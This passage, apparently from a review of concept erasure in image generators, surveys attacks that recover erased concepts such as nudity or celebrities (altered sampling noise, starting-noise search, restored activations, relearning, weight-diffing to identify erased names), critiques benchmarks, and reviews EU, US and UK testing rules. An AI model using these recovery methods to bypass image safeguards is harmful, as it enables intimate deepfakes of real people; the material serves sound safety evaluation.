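A low CCS suggests that the concept has been removed. Deng and colleagues also treat a high CRS as evidence of removal, but by their definition, a model that rebuilt the reference picture perfectly would score 1, which ought to mean that the concept is still there. Until somebody resolves this contradiction, only the CCS is usable.

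After erasing ten objects from SDXL, Deng and colleagues report a CCS of 0.18 for their own method, AVCE, and 0.62 to 0.85 for the six other methods that still produced usable images. They conclude that erasure methods built to resist adversarial prompts leave the concept inside the model. Their SDXL results are weak evidence for this, because an audit for hidden concepts is informative only when ordinary prompts no longer produce the concept. With the six other methods, ordinary prompts still produced the objects 64 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent before erasure.

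AVCE's lead also needs an independent check. Its developers used signals from the audit while training it, so it may be tuned to this particular test. They did not test whether further training could restore the concept, which they list as a limitation.

### Changing the noise

The last column of the earlier table comes from a test that supplies no picture. Lu and colleagues added extra random noise after each step, so that the generation process moved further from its usual path. If an erasure method only steers the model away from a concept, some of these altered paths may still produce it.

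The researchers tried seven noise levels, ran the test several times, and kept the image that best matched the concept. Repetition alone could account for UCE's result, since seven independent tries at its ordinary rate of 4.4 percent would succeed at least once 27 percent of the time. It doesn't account for ESD-u's result of 27.7 percent, since seven tries at its ordinary rate of 1 percent would give only about 7 percent.

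Lu and colleagues checked the erasure with a sampler that adds no randomness. Standard samplers that add some randomness still produced the erased concept 13 to 21 percent of the time with UCE and the two versions of ESD. Anyone running an open-weight model can change the sampler, so a developer should test the common ones before claiming that a concept has been erased.

A more elaborate approach is to search for the starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took pictures of erased concepts and ran the edited model backwards to find noise from which it would reproduce each one. They succeeded for every picture in their dataset, with every erasure method they tried.

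However, the starting noise can itself encode the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally starts from 16,384 random numbers, as many as its compressed version of the finished image contains, whereas a learned text vector has 768. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore checked whether their noise resembled the random noise the model normally starts from. The results for erased concepts overlapped with those for a reference set of pictures, which counts against the explanation that the picture was simply hidden in unusual noise.

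They also found many different starting points for the same picture, some of them by working from pictures of other things. This could mean that the erased concept is easy to reach, or equally that this kind of search can reach almost any picture, including one of an object absent from the training data. Running the search on such an object would help distinguish these explanations.

### Restoring the model's internal activity

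Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, intervene inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and pick 30 features whose response to the concept is weaker in the edited model. They then add the original model's response back into the edited model while it generates scenes that they did not use to choose the features.

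They tested 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A combination counted as a recovery if the intervention beat randomly chosen features by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. They recovered the concept in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

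These totals are exploratory and probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the test and counted the better result for each combination. One version recovered 22 of the 67 and the other 37, while the combined count was 40. In the exploratory results for cats erased with UCE, the intervention worked 76 percent of the time. When the researchers fixed the intervention in advance and generated new images, it worked for 7 of 48, or 15 percent.

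The controls are better than most. In one comparison, the chosen features succeeded 40 percent of the time on average, compared with 2 percent for random features and 4 percent for features belonging to a different concept, so a general disturbance of the network doesn't explain the recoveries.

But the controls can't show where the concept came from, because the restored activity was copied from a model that still had it. Adding that activity could bring out the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Shi and colleagues accept that the edited model may be building the concept from the added activity, and they leave open how much of the concept the model had kept.

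### Concepts that return with further training

Relearning means recovering an erased concept by training the model further. It is most worrying when it happens by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) erased ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using MACE, which edits cross-attention and adds small trained adjustments. They then trained the edited model on harmless material, as a company might to adapt it to its own product.

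Erased celebrities began to reappear after further training. A celebrity detector measured 16 percent resurgence after 1,000 steps with 50 training samples, and 12 percent after only 20 steps with 250 samples. In another case, researchers erased cars from a model, but after harmless training the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car.

This test gives stronger evidence of suppression than most of those above because the training pictures don't have to contain the concept. If a celebrity's face returns after training on pictures that don't include it, the model must have kept most of what it needs to draw that face. Anyone repeating the test should search the training pictures for the concept and measure how often the model drew it before the training, because a few stray photographs or an erasure that was incomplete from the start could produce the same result.

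Deliberately retraining a model on an erased concept gives more evidence of whether the concept is still there. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) describes a method that starts with a few pictures of the erased concept, creates variations on them, and trains the edited model on the enlarged set. The method restored concepts so quickly that the researchers called the erasure "short-term forgetting".

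Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, trained erased models to match the original model's behaviour on the concept. This required the original model but no outside pictures. They tested six erasure methods on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 [dev], which has a very different design. Relearning raised the average rate of explicit nudity, measured with NudeNet, from 8.6 to 40.3 percent on Stable Diffusion and from 7.6 to 50.5 percent on FLUX.

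Among these six models, resistance to prompt attacks was again a poor guide to resistance to relearning. On FLUX, no prompt attack got nudity from the MACE-edited model more than 15 percent of the time, but relearning did so 58 percent of the time, the highest rate among the six. MACE was designed for Stable Diffusion, so the FLUX version may have been weaker than the original.

### Weights that reveal what the developer erased

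An edited model can also reveal which concepts its developer tried to erase. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents TRACER, a tool that compares a model's weights before and after erasure, without generating any images. It looks for words whose representation inside the model matches the pattern of changes, adds them to a list one at a time, and stops when no remaining word stands out.

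The researchers tested TRACER on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, with 1 to 20 objects erased at once. Depending on the setting, it identified the exact set of erased objects in 94 to 100 percent of the edited models, usually within seconds. Comparing images from before and after erasure worked much less well. When ESD had erased five objects, this method found 16 percent of the targets, even when the testers knew how many to look for.

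TRACER gets its information from the difference between two sets of weights. Even a perfect removal might leave a recognisable difference, so TRACER's success isn't evidence that the concept remains in the model. The risk is to confidentiality. If a developer erases the likenesses of people who have complained about deepfakes, an attacker could use the release to identify them.

The attacker needs both sets of weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased names, so an ordinary word list might miss a private individual. Once the attacker knows the target, they can concentrate on recovering it, for example by fine-tuning, as George and colleagues did in *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025).

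### What a recovery proves

Most of the recovery tests above could put back a concept that the model had lost, as a learned vector can. A successful recovery is therefore weaker evidence that the model kept the concept when the test itself supplies more information about it.

| Test | What the tester supplies | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a picture (Lu and colleagues) | A picture that the original model began | The original model |
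| Extra noise (Lu and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the prompt | Standard samplers |
| Latent-space audit (Deng and colleagues) | A noisy picture of the concept | Other erasure methods |
| Starting noise (Rusanovsky and colleagues) | Noise calculated from a picture of the concept | A reference set of pictures |
| Restored activity (Shi and colleagues) | Activity copied from the original model | Random features and another concept's features |
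| Harmless training (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | Material without the concept | Different amounts of training |
| Concept Score Relearning (Tae and colleagues) | The original model's behaviour as a target | The erased model before relearning, and other attacks |

None of the comparisons listed here uses a model that never trained on the concept. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) calls such a model a "retrain model". To make one for the internet character Grumpy Cat, a developer would remove every training example that contains Grumpy Cat and retrain from scratch.

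The original model gives a ceiling for each test, and the never-trained model would give a floor. With both, a tester could calculate how much of the gap the erasure left:

share retained = (erased model's score − never-trained model's score) ÷ (original model's score − never-trained model's score)

UCE scored 42.7 percent when it completed images from the fifth generation step, and the original model scored 78 percent. If a model never trained on the concept scored 5 percent, the share of the concept retained would be (42.7 − 5) ÷ (78 − 5), or about 52 percent. If that model scored 40 percent, the share would be about 7 percent, which would be evidence of fairly thorough removal.

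Lu and colleagues' results include a rough substitute for the floor, which is the score of a model that never trained on the concept. Given the same five-step start, the gradient-ascent model produced the concept only 1.1 percent of the time, so the start alone doesn't force the concept to appear. This suggests that UCE left some of the concept in the model. The substitute is imperfect because gradient ascent pushes a model away from the concept, and it had also damaged this model's ability to draw unrelated things. An undamaged model that had never trained on the concept might score higher.

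For relearning, the useful measure is cost. The tester trains both models until they reach the same success rate, say 50 percent, and records how many pictures each one needed:

saving = 1 − (pictures the erased model needs ÷ pictures the never-trained model needs)

If the never-trained model needs 300 pictures and the erased model needs only 30, which is 90 percent fewer, the erasure probably only suppressed the concept. If the erased model needs 290, that is about 3 percent fewer, as expected if the concept was removed. Testers could count training steps or computing time instead, as long as they treat both models alike and repeat the training with different random seeds.

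Damage to the erased model's general ability to learn can hide a saving. Suppose both models need 200 pictures to learn the concept, so there appears to be no saving. The tester then teaches both models an unrelated new object, and the erased model needs 400 pictures while the other needs 100. The erased model is four times slower at learning in general, yet it learned the erased concept as fast as the other model did. After correcting for this, the saving is 1 − 1 ÷ 4, or 75 percent.

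Testers can run the whole experiment on small models, which is cheaper than training a second full-size model. They train one small model with the concept and one without, erase the concept from the first, and compare how much training each then needs to learn it. This tests the erasure method, though, and the result may not hold for a much larger product. Testers can also replace the control model with an unfamiliar concept, such as a cartoon character invented after the model's training ended.

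It is difficult to get a model that has never trained on a broad concept. Filtering one cartoon cat out of the training data is feasible, but filtering out nudity is much harder, as Stable Diffusion 2.0 showed. Even without nudity in its training data, a model that has trained on swimwear and anatomy drawings may need few examples to learn it. If so, finding that the erased model needs almost as many examples as the never-trained one would be weak evidence that the erased model is safe.

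### Matching the test to the release

A developer who keeps the weights behind an API only needs to show that suppression of the concept withstands what users can do, not that the concept has been removed. Users can't insert partially generated images, alter the network's activations or retrain the model unless the product lets them.

Which of the deeper tests still apply depends on the product's features. If users can upload a photograph, mask part of it and have the model fill the gap, the developer should run the inpainting test and score only the filled area. If customers can fine-tune the model through the service, the developer should test both harmless training and deliberate relearning, with the checks on uploaded training data switched on.

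Publishing a model's weights lets an attacker run every test in this section. It also rules out relying on add-ons that users can delete, such as SAFREE. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) excludes detachable modules from its comparison for that reason.

When the original model is also public, relearning an erased concept with its help is a useful laboratory test but an unlikely attack, because somebody who wants nudity from an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can download the original instead. Erasure can still stop products built on the edited model from showing nudity by accident. The most important tests for that purpose are ordinary prompts, different samplers and further training on harmless data, since a company that adapts the model to its own catalogue could revive the concept without noticing.

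If the original model stays private, an attacker has to teach the erased model the concept from pictures. How much less training this takes than teaching a model that never learned the concept measures how much the erased model helps the attacker. For CSAM, only an authorised tester could measure this difference directly.

A saving of zero would mean that erasure had worked as well as leaving the concept out of the training data, but an attacker with 300 pictures could still teach the model the concept from scratch.

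## What erasure damages, and how benchmarks score it

A model that produces only noise would pass most tests of erasure, because it never draws the erased concept. An attack success rate of zero therefore means little unless the tester also measures what the model can still draw.

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the target was unsafe content, MACE resisted Ring-A-Bell's prompts best, though they still succeeded 36 percent of the time. MACE was also the worst at following ordinary captions. Its images averaged −1.40 on ImageReward, a model that estimates how well people would think an image fits its prompt, compared with 0.17 for the original model's images.

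### What the usual measures miss

The most common measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers. The tester then calculates the average (μ) of each set and its covariance (Σ), which describes how the numbers vary together:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

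A lower FID is better, and pure noise would score very badly. But the formula doesn't include the prompts, so shuffling the images until every caption had the wrong picture wouldn't change the FID. The FID can also improve when the model loses a specific ability. After Kim and colleagues used MACE to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the FID fell from 14.1 to 12.6, although the model could hardly draw stars.

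The CLIP score does take prompts into account. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and text into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between each image's vector and its caption's. Averaging over thousands of ordinary captions can make a serious loss look small. When STEREO erased nudity, the CLIP score fell only from 0.314 to 0.291, even though the people in the model's pictures had become barely recognisable.

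A third measure is accuracy on retained concepts. The tester asks for things that the developer did not erase, and a classifier checks whether they appear. This can detect the loss of a concept only if the tester's list includes it. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark builds its list from the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP places closest to the erased concept, which can reveal damage few people would think to look for. For example, the original model drew a banana in eight of ten images. After the researchers erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, the ESD version did so in two of ten and the Receler version in one.

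### Harmless concepts that disappear with the target

Kim and colleagues studied harmless things that often appear in the same pictures as the erased concept, which they call CARE (co-occurring associated retained concepts). They chose a person for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style, and fresh water for the tench, a fish. To calculate the CARE score, the tester asks the edited model for the harmless concept. CLIP then compares each image with the concept's name and 80 names of unrelated objects:

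CARE score = images for which CLIP ranks the harmless concept first ÷ all images

The table gives the scores, along with the success rate of a learned-vector attack on nudity.

| Erasure method | Nudity recovered | Person | Stars | Fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 53% | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| MACE | 62% | 0.95 | 0.05 | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 65% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
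| AGE | 27% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| STEREO | 20% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 11% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Among the earlier methods, STEREO resisted the attack best but did the most damage to the model's ability to generate people. MACE preserved that ability but lost the ability to generate stars, so how well a method preserves one harmless concept is a poor guide to how well it preserves another.

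ReCARE, Kim and colleagues' own method, did well on both counts. It collects words that describe pictures of the target, discards those too close or too distant in meaning, and trains the model to keep its original response to the rest. The words it kept include "person", "stars" and "freshwater", so the test used concepts that ReCARE had trained the model to preserve. A follow-up test took its ten harmless concepts from the same word list. Neither test measures how well ReCARE protects concepts outside that list.

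The CARE score correlated strongly (0.905) with people's counts of the images that contained the concept. But it depends heavily on the chosen word. After AdvUnlearn erased nudity, the score was 0.87 for "lady" and 0.20 for "human".

The score also depends on the model that ranks the words. Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, and report that the order of the methods stayed consistent. Their printed scores contradict this. AdvUnlearn rose from 0.36 to 0.80, the highest score, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.26. The 0.80 may be a misprint, since the text describes AdvUnlearn as weak under both models. But ESD's score also changed, falling from 0.89 to 0.23, below STEREO's 0.28. Until someone explains the disagreement, testers should have people check a sample of the images.

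### Three benchmark suites

*UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around artistic styles and everyday objects. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) is a software library from Imperial College London that runs many erasure methods through the same tests. The table compares both with the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark.

| | UnlearnCanvas | Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | eval-unlearn |
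|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.5, retrained on the benchmark's pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Erasure methods | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| Concepts | 60 styles, 20 objects | 33 celebrities, styles, characters and kinds of unsafe content | Nudity on its leaderboard; users can add others |
| Attacks | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, Prompting4Debugging |
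| What the model keeps | Other styles and objects | Related concepts, the rest of the prompt | Retained concepts, including prompts the user supplies |
| Image quality and fit to prompt | FID | FID, aesthetic score, ImageReward, PickScore | FID, CLIP score, questions about the image |

None of the three suites tests the model with a learned vector or with further training to restore the concept, so a good score on any of them is not enough evidence to support an open-weight release.

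UnlearnCanvas took photographs of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to redraw each in 60 styles. It then retrained Stable Diffusion on the results, and a classifier could recognise the styles in 98 percent of generated images. A classifier trained on real paintings had recognised only about half. However, the UnlearnCanvas styles are artificially distinct, so real artists' styles may be harder to separate.

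ESD and UCE both blocked the erased style about 98 percent of the time, so a benchmark that tested only erasure would score them about the same. But after erasure, the ESD model still drew other styles correctly in 81 percent of images and objects in 94 percent, compared with 60 and 48 percent for the UCE model.

In 14 of 18 comparisons, erasing a style harmed objects more than it harmed other styles, or erasing an object harmed styles more than it harmed other objects. Erasing one object in one style, such as dogs painted in the manner of Van Gogh, was particularly difficult to do without damage. ESD erased the target 91 percent of the time, but the model then drew other objects in that style only 5 percent of the time, and the same object in other styles only 15 percent.

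No method led on every measure in UnlearnCanvas. When erasing objects, SalUn preserved the most, keeping 96 percent accuracy on other objects and nearly 100 percent on styles. But it blocked the target 87 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for UCE. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, all nine methods blocked the target less than 60 percent of the time.

Moon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far more prompts, about 16,000 per concept. Of the seven methods, Receler was best at suppressing the target, resisting attacks and handling translated prompts, but worst at drawing everything else a prompt asked for. With another method, Concept Ablation, an erased celebrity appeared in 2.2 percent of images from English prompts but 12.8 percent of those from prompts in five other European languages.

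The two benchmarks rank UCE very differently. It had the worst FID of nine methods in UnlearnCanvas, at 182, but ranked first of seven for image quality in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. The absolute FID values aren't comparable between the two. UCE's ranks may differ because it protects a list of concepts that the developer chooses, and different lists could give different results. The retrained base model may also contribute.

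eval-unlearn could make such disagreements easier to trace, because it runs every method through one pipeline and records the full settings. Mansi and colleagues publish nudity scores for the 12 methods on a public leaderboard and report significant trade-offs between erasure and image quality.

### Good pictures can outweigh failed safeguards

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark also ranks the methods on nine measures and averages the ranks. UCE has the best average, 2.8, although it ranks sixth of seven at both suppressing the target and resisting attacks. After UCE was used to erase unsafe content, the model still produced it for 60 percent of prompts, compared with 65 percent for the original model. Q16 classified those images, and its errors may exaggerate the failure. When Moon and colleagues later tested nudity alone with NudeNet, UCE cut the rate roughly in half. Even so, a developer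 who chose by average rank would have picked one of the least safe methods.

Kim and colleagues combine their results in a single ratio, using three values between 0 and 1. Defence is the share of learned-vector attacks that fail, and utility is the CLIP score rescaled so that 0.25 becomes 0 and 0.32 becomes 1. The third is the CARE score. Plotted on a three-axis chart, they form a triangle, and the ratio is its area as a share of the largest possible triangle:

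ratio = (defence × utility + utility × CARE + CARE × defence) ÷ 3

The original model, with nothing erased, has a defence score of 0.43, a utility score of 0.91 and a CARE score of 0.97, so its ratio is (0.39 + 0.88 + 0.42) ÷ 3, or 0.56. AGE has the same ratio, although it cut the attack's success rate from 57 to 27 percent. More than half of the original model's ratio comes from utility × CARE, which doesn't measure safety. A model that stopped no attacks but was perfect on the other two axes would score 0.33, higher than STEREO's 0.21, even though STEREO stopped 80 percent of attacks.

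The published ratios also contain errors. For five of the ten methods tested on nudity, the formula gives a different result from the one Kim and colleagues report. The largest gap is for SPM, which should have 0.67 instead of 0.30. ReCARE still comes first, with 0.76.

For CASE, Moon and colleagues combine target suppression, resistance to Ring-A-Bell, retention and image quality in a harmonic mean, which penalises a single low value more heavily than an ordinary average does. This doesn't solve the problem either. AdaVD had no visible effect on ordinary requests for nudity, yet it scored 0.460, slightly above the unedited model's 0.449. ESD scored only 0.313 because it had badly damaged related concepts.

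It is safer to set a maximum attack success rate first and compare only the methods that meet it, so that attractive pictures can't make up for a failed safeguard. With a limit of 30 percent for nudity, only AGE, STEREO and ReCARE would remain of Kim and colleagues' ten methods. The developer could then choose among those three by what they preserve.

### Erasing many concepts

A company that receives complaints from artists may have to erase many styles, and damage that looks tolerable after one erasure can build up. Zhang and colleagues erased six styles in sequence. With the UCE method, average accuracy on retained concepts dropped from 81 to 29 percent after the second request. Across the methods, later erasures also brought back some styles that earlier ones had blocked. A developer who handles requests as they arrive should therefore retest every earlier target each time.

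Erasing many styles at once also causes damage. Moon and colleagues erased up to 100 styles together and used CLIP similarity to measure how closely images matched prompts for erased and retained styles. A good method scores low for erased styles and high for retained ones. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Erasure method | Retained, 1 style erased | Retained, 100 erased | Erased, 100 erased | Gap at 100 |
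|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 25.1 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| MACE | 18.8 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| UCE | 25.4 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| CURE | 25.7 | 25.7 | 26.4 | −0.7 |

CURE preserved the other styles almost perfectly because it had stopped erasing anything. CASE kept the widest gap, but its own developers ran the test. Its match to retained styles still fell by about a fifth, and the damage may have been worse because the developers gave it no list of styles to protect.

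*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing a broad concept such as "car" can leave a narrower one such as "red car" intact, and that erasing the narrower concepts one by one works better than erasing them together. It also found that erasing "red car" can damage "red bus", so neighbouring concepts need to be checked after each erasure.

### Results on SDXL and FLUX

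Rankings of erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are weak evidence about newer models. Methods such as ESD, UCE and MACE mainly edit separate cross-attention layers, which FLUX doesn't have, according to *EraseAnything++* (2026). FLUX also uses a text encoder that interprets whole sentences, so even after an edit changes how the model responds to one word, the rest of the prompt may still produce the concept.

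Some erasure methods cannot yet be compared on newer models. *GEM* leaves out Receler and STEREO, two of the more robust methods on older models, because the methods or their available code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

Erasure methods that edit the text encoder transfer unevenly to FLUX. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes a method that edits only the CLIP text encoder, which FLUX also uses. Putting the edited encoder into FLUX gave results competitive with methods that retrain FLUX itself. Diff-Q, another text-encoder method, had little effect when transferred to FLUX the same way.

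Moon and colleagues found a similar difference when they erased cartoon characters from SDXL and FLUX. Edits calculated from the model's internal activity, as in CASE, suppressed the characters much better than edits calculated from text vectors, after which the characters often appeared almost as frequently as before. SDXL has cross-attention layers and FLUX doesn't, so the lack of these layers can't fully explain why text-vector edits work less well.

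In October 2025, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* noted that FLUX had no systematic benchmark for how well erasure withstands attack. Mansi and colleagues released eval-unlearn almost a year later, but it does not fill this gap because they leave even SDXL to future work. A developer who erases a concept from FLUX must therefore run both the attacks and the retention tests on the edited model.

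## Laws, standards and outside testers

European Union law now penalises companies that offer an image generator without adequate safeguards against intimate deepfakes and CSAM, but lets them decide how to test those safeguards. The ban amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban. In March 2026, the Council and the European Parliament each added a version of it to a bill meant to simplify the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

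### What the European ban requires

The EU AI Act's new ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show, without explicit consent, an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. It also covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt.

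A provider may not market a system intended to make such material. A general-purpose generator is also illegal if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. People and companies that merely use a generator break the ban only if they use it in order to make such material.

The recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which guide interpretation but impose no duties, give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, suggests that a provider relying on its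 terms of use alone would struggle to show this.

The word "demonstrably" makes some kind of testing hard to avoid, but the recitals don't specify a test, a number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. A provider that sent 200 plain requests and one that ran a search like RISE could both claim to have demonstrated that their safeguards work. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on applying the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The final version could therefore be more specific.

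The legal definitions affect which images a tester should count. The ban on intimate imagery excludes invented people, cartoons and physically impossible bodies, so a nude picture of an invented adult can break OpenAI's rules without falling under the ban. A general success rate for nudity, such as RISE's, therefore doesn't measure compliance with the ban.

The ban covers an edit that exposes more of a person's body, but not one that only changes the background of an existing nude photograph. A judge for edited photographs therefore has to compare the uploaded picture with the result, which NudeNet can't do because it scores one picture at a time.

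Testers can avoid making non-consensual images by using photographs of adults who have given explicit consent, or a synthetic person, as AI Forensics did. A model that undresses either would probably undress a stranger too. The test would miss safeguards that recognise famous faces, so checking those would require a consenting public figure. For CSAM, the recitals allow for legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defence.

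Providers must allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards "without significant technical modification", but what counts as significant is harder to judge for open-weight models. Using an unusual prompt clearly doesn't count, while retraining a model on thousands of pictures probably does. Deleting a detachable filter or adding a third-party LoRA takes little work, and a regulator could reasonably call either insignificant, but the recitals leave this unclear. A cautious developer would therefore test the model with its filter removed and with popular LoRAs added.

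National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. With some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises generators embedded in very large online platforms and systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on. For an embedded generator, such as Grok on X, the Commission will start with the risk assessments and independent audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. According to Cuatrecasas, the AI Office can also demand information and carry out inspections, which could give it test records that providers do not publish.

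On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. The requests concern app distribution and do not show what evidence the AI Office will accept from a company that makes a generator.

### Adversarial testing of the largest models

A separate provision of the AI Act, Article 55, explicitly requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to Cooley.

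The Act presumes systemic risk when the training of a model used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models below that level. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was far below it. Its model card reports 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, each of which can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ relevant operations a second:

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

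Even at this theoretical maximum, training would have used about a sixtieth of the threshold. Newer image models may use much more. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a text-to-image model can count as general-purpose if its training used at least about 10²³ operations. Its provider must then meet duties such as documenting the model, but Article 55 applies only if the model also has systemic risk.

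Native generators are harder to classify. The duty probably covers a generator that is part of the same model as a large chatbot, but it may not cover a separate image model. Outsiders can't tell which case applies to ChatGPT Images without knowing its architecture.

The duty may also fail to cover the most common abuse. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An image explaining how to make a toxin fits this list more easily than an intimate deepfake. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. These could include large-scale abuse imagery, but the provider is the first to decide whether they do.

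Where the Code applies, evaluators must try as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as a realistic attacker would. Signatories must generally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, and report the results to the AI Office. But according to the recitals to the European Union regulation, signing the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act.

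### American and British law

The Take It Down Act of 2025, the main US federal law on intimate deepfakes, criminalises publishing them and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, but it does not require anyone to test image generators. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closer to a testing rule by requiring developers of the largest models to share their red-teaming results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

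California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it excludes intimate deepfakes.

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 provides for authorised testing but does not require it. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services such as social networks to assess the risk of illegal content. The assessment can cover an image generator built into the network, but the Act does not prescribe an adversarial test.

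### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on generative AI, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It covers 12 risks, including obscene and abusive content, and recommends red teaming by people with varied backgrounds and expertise. NIST AI 100-4, published later that year, deals more directly with images. It lists red teaming alongside data filters, prompt filters and output filters as a way to prevent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In January 2026, NIST issued a draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, but it covers language models.

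The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards are the most useful of these documents for deciding how strong a test attack must be. A developer first states which outcomes the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering, and what resources those attackers have. It then gathers evidence that the safeguards meet these requirements, plans further checks after release, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. A developer who lists only casual users as attackers can follow every step and still run a weak test, but readers can at least see and dispute that choice.

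ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are writing a series on testing AI. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies existing software-testing standards to AI systems. Part 7, on red teaming, is unfinished. National standards bodies list it as an approved work item, an early stage that it reached in April 2025. Its planned scope is "technology-agnostic guidance" on identifying risks and attack routes and on planning and running tests, so it is unlikely to set a budget or pass mark for image generators. Part 8 will build on Part 7, but only for systems that turn text into text.

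A European security standard, ETSI EN 304 223, calls for security testing before release and again before an operator deploys the system. It also encourages independent testing, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, an article by HackerOne, which sells such testing. The article describes the tests as required, but a technical standard binds only organisations that adopt it or must follow it under a law or contract.

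The table compares the European rules with the two most relevant pieces of guidance.

| | Who must follow it | Attack strength | Coverage | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Providers and users of AI systems | Foreseeable circumvention without significant technical modification | Intimate images of identifiable people, CSAM | Provider must be able to demonstrate adequate safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | State-of-the-art methods | Systemic risks | Provider documents its tests |
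| Code of Practice | Signatories | Effort of a realistic attacker | Four specified risks and any others the provider identifies | Report to the AI Office |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Nobody | No minimum | 12 risks | Recommends documentation |
| AI Security Institute principles | Nobody | Developer defines the attacker | Developer defines the outcomes to prevent | Written case that the evidence is sufficient |

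None of the five sets an attack budget, an acceptable success rate or a minimum accuracy for the judge. A law that set these numbers could soon be outdated, because attacks and products change within months. A regulator could instead require every provider to state its own numbers and justify them.

### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves but sometimes bring in others. Stability AI, for example, had a British police unit test Stable Diffusion 3. Independent researchers can also test a public service without asking the company. They choose their own questions and decide what to publish, but they usually have only black-box access and may break the company's terms of use.

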